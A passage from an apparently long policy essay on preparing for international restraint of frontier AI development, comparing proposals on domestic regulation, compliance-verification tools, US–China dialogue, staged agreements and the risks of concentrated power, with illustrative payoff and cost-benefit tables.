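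Laws should also be easy to update. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to change the $100 million threshold, which would have taken much longer than having a regulator change it.

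Winter and Bullock mainly aim to keep domestic regulation possible. They think a treaty banning frontier AI development would be bad policy and is unrealistic in the near term. A government that followed their advice could control its own labs at short notice, but it would still have no way to prove this to a rival.

### Building the inspection tools early

IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on technology for checking compliance with AI agreements. It warns that without better tools, governments that wanted to slow one dangerous activity might have to shut down whole data centres. It proposes that companies, charities and government form a consortium to develop these tools. The consortium would provide test equipment, since a single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and build a pilot data centre that outsiders could check.

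One of its ideas is a contest in which each team would run a small cluster of chips under a mock agreement with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. This would expose weaknesses in the verification tools before a real treaty depended on them.

IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to get better at finding foreign data centres without anyone's permission. Project Vela, the American research programme that developed ways to monitor the 1963 test ban, is a precedent for both kinds of work.

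### Talking to China without waiting for a deal

Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that the United States and China can reach a binding, enforceable agreement now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country chooses to make its own AI safer, whatever the other does. The two would exchange warnings and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

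These talks wouldn't require American officials to trust Chinese colleagues who say they take a danger seriously, because a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought about it. Without contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is being reckless. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that the approach may not be enough.

IFP wants the US and China to do more with their existing dialogue by writing matching guidelines for the risks of AI that does AI research and discussing which inspection tools they would accept. Barnett suggests that the two governments tell each other where their main data centres are and what their labs' latest models can do.

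Sheehan insists that the United States shouldn't loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because a half-hearted concession won't make anything safer. That is sensible for an exchange of testing methods, but a binding limit would require China to give up something valuable, and it would probably want chips in return.

IFP wants to tighten those controls. It thinks the American lead could grow to more than two years in the best case, which would give Washington more time and leverage. But under the payoffs in Gan's model, a wide lead can leave both sides with less reason to make a deal.

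| Proposal | What it would keep possible | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | A strict limit on training that rivals can check | Better algorithms and released models |
| Winter and Bullock | Quick, competent regulation at home | Proof for a rival |
| IFP | Limits on particular kinds of AI research | Whether a wider American lead puts both sides off a deal |
| Sheehan | Officials who understand each other's concerns | Any way to enforce a promise |

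The proposals mostly fit together. Sheehan's is the easiest to start, but on its own it would do little to stop chips from scattering.

### Could an agreement begin with transparency?

These ideas could become stages of a single agreement. The two governments would first exchange the information Barnett lists. They would then agree on what level of automated AI research is too dangerous, and test inspection tools in a few data centres. Limits would apply only once a lab reached the agreed level.

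Even the first stage carries some risk, because an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this could help, because both countries would have more reason to keep the agreement if each could destroy the other's data centres after a breach.

Carlsmith also prefers stages to a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new step, and the rules would continue to apply afterwards. A national regulator can read a company's secret evidence and approve its next model without building any AI itself, but rival countries have no neutral body that both would trust with such secrets. If Chinese officials helped to assess an American model, Washington would expect the methods behind it to reach Beijing, where a hidden project could use them.

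The stages could also stall. Exchanging information requires little sacrifice, so both governments might do that, announce a success and go no further. Fixed dates for the later stages would at least make it obvious that they had stopped.

### Would governments ever use the option?

The rule assumes that governments will use restraint if it is necessary and possible. They might instead treat the preparations as a reason to carry on, believing they can always stop later.

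Preparation could make restraint less likely if it also makes governments feel safer. Suppose that without preparation, restraint is possible 30% of the time and frightened governments choose it in 60% of those cases, so they restrain AI 18% of the time. With preparation, restraint is possible 50% of the time, but governments choose it in only 30% of those cases, so they restrain AI 15% of the time.

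One remedy is to decide beforehand what evidence would lead to action and who would act. IFP wants the government to set such thresholds. But crossing one would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources away from risky research, and IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the plan, so action could easily be delayed. A firmer threshold could be wrong, though, because the danger is hard to measure.

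Winter and Bullock discuss the opposite worry, that a government with new powers will be too eager to use them. They rely on elected politicians to prevent this and leave broader emergency powers out of their recommendations. Most of their recommendations give officials information and staff, which are harder to misuse than a power to shut companies down.

### When beliefs about the window change it

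Leaders who expect another chance later have less reason to prepare, and failing to prepare makes that chance less likely. Leaders who think they have one last chance may sign a deal that nobody can check, or decide after a failed summit that they must race. Either belief can be wrong. A better missile deal followed the failure of 1982, but a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles would have had to come before the tests were finished.

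Carlsmith warns that expecting a rival to race can be self-fulfilling. In his illustration, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence, 60% if the rival builds it first and 10% if both hold back. Suppose also that each country is equally likely to win a race, and that your country values a future it leads at 1, a future the rival leads at 0.4 and a shared future at 0.7.

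| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Race | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Holding back is the better choice only if you think the rival is more than about 57% likely to do the same. If talk of a lost last chance lowers your confidence from 60% to 50%, racing becomes the better choice, even though the technology hasn't changed. Leaders can avoid some of this loss of confidence by saying that delay makes a good agreement less likely, without naming a final date that they can't know.

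### Who would control the brakes?

Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", meaning the ability to slow AI if it becomes necessary, but thinks using them could do serious harm. International restraint might require one country, or one joint project, to become powerful enough to impose it on everyone else, and whoever held that power could abuse it. Monitoring work on algorithms is especially worrying, because a government would have to watch researchers closely to be confident that none was breaking the rules.

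Restraint could also help authoritarian states, since democracies might limit their own labs while those states carried on, or a pause might give those states time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. But an unrestrained race can concentrate power too, and slowing down could give societies time to prepare for that. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

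Delay also does harm, because people die whom safe, advanced AI might have saved, and other disasters can happen in the meantime. Carlsmith estimates that an ideal slowdown is worth continuing while it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point each year. He expects the first few years to meet that standard easily but is less sure about decades.

On this view, some preparations are riskier than others. Research into inspection tools gives nobody much power, but a system for tracking researchers could give power to whoever runs it from the day it starts.

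### What is useful even if no agreement ever comes?

If a measure brings a separate benefit b, it is worth doing when p × (q₂ − q₁) × V + b > c. If b alone is larger than c, the case for the measure doesn't depend on any guess about AI or China.

| Measure | Use without an agreement | Use with one |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Prevents theft by spies and criminals | Leaves fewer hidden copies |
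| Repairing software and detecting new diseases | Limits damage from attacks and epidemics | Lets governments tolerate more capable AI before they need limits |
| Government testing and whistleblower protection | Reveals dangerous models earlier | Shows when to apply a limit |
| Register of chips | Exposes smuggling | Gives inspectors a starting count |
| Inspection tools | Let labs prove to each other that they left out dangerous data | Check the agreement |
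| Exchange of testing methods | Makes accidents in either country less likely | Gives negotiators shared terms |
| Joint US–China thresholds | Some guidance for each country's own rules | Decide when limits begin |

The measures in the first three rows are the easiest to justify. IFP wants the United States to spend $80 million a year on detecting new diseases early, which would also help against natural epidemics. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. In the invented example, ten years of that funding would be worth its cost if it made restraint about 0.08 percentage points more likely, even if the office did nothing else useful.

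The chip register and the protection of model weights should come first, because governments can't later record the sale of chips that have already disappeared or recover a stolen model. The pilot data centre and the joint thresholds depend much more on an eventual agreement, and governments could still speed up that work later by spending more.
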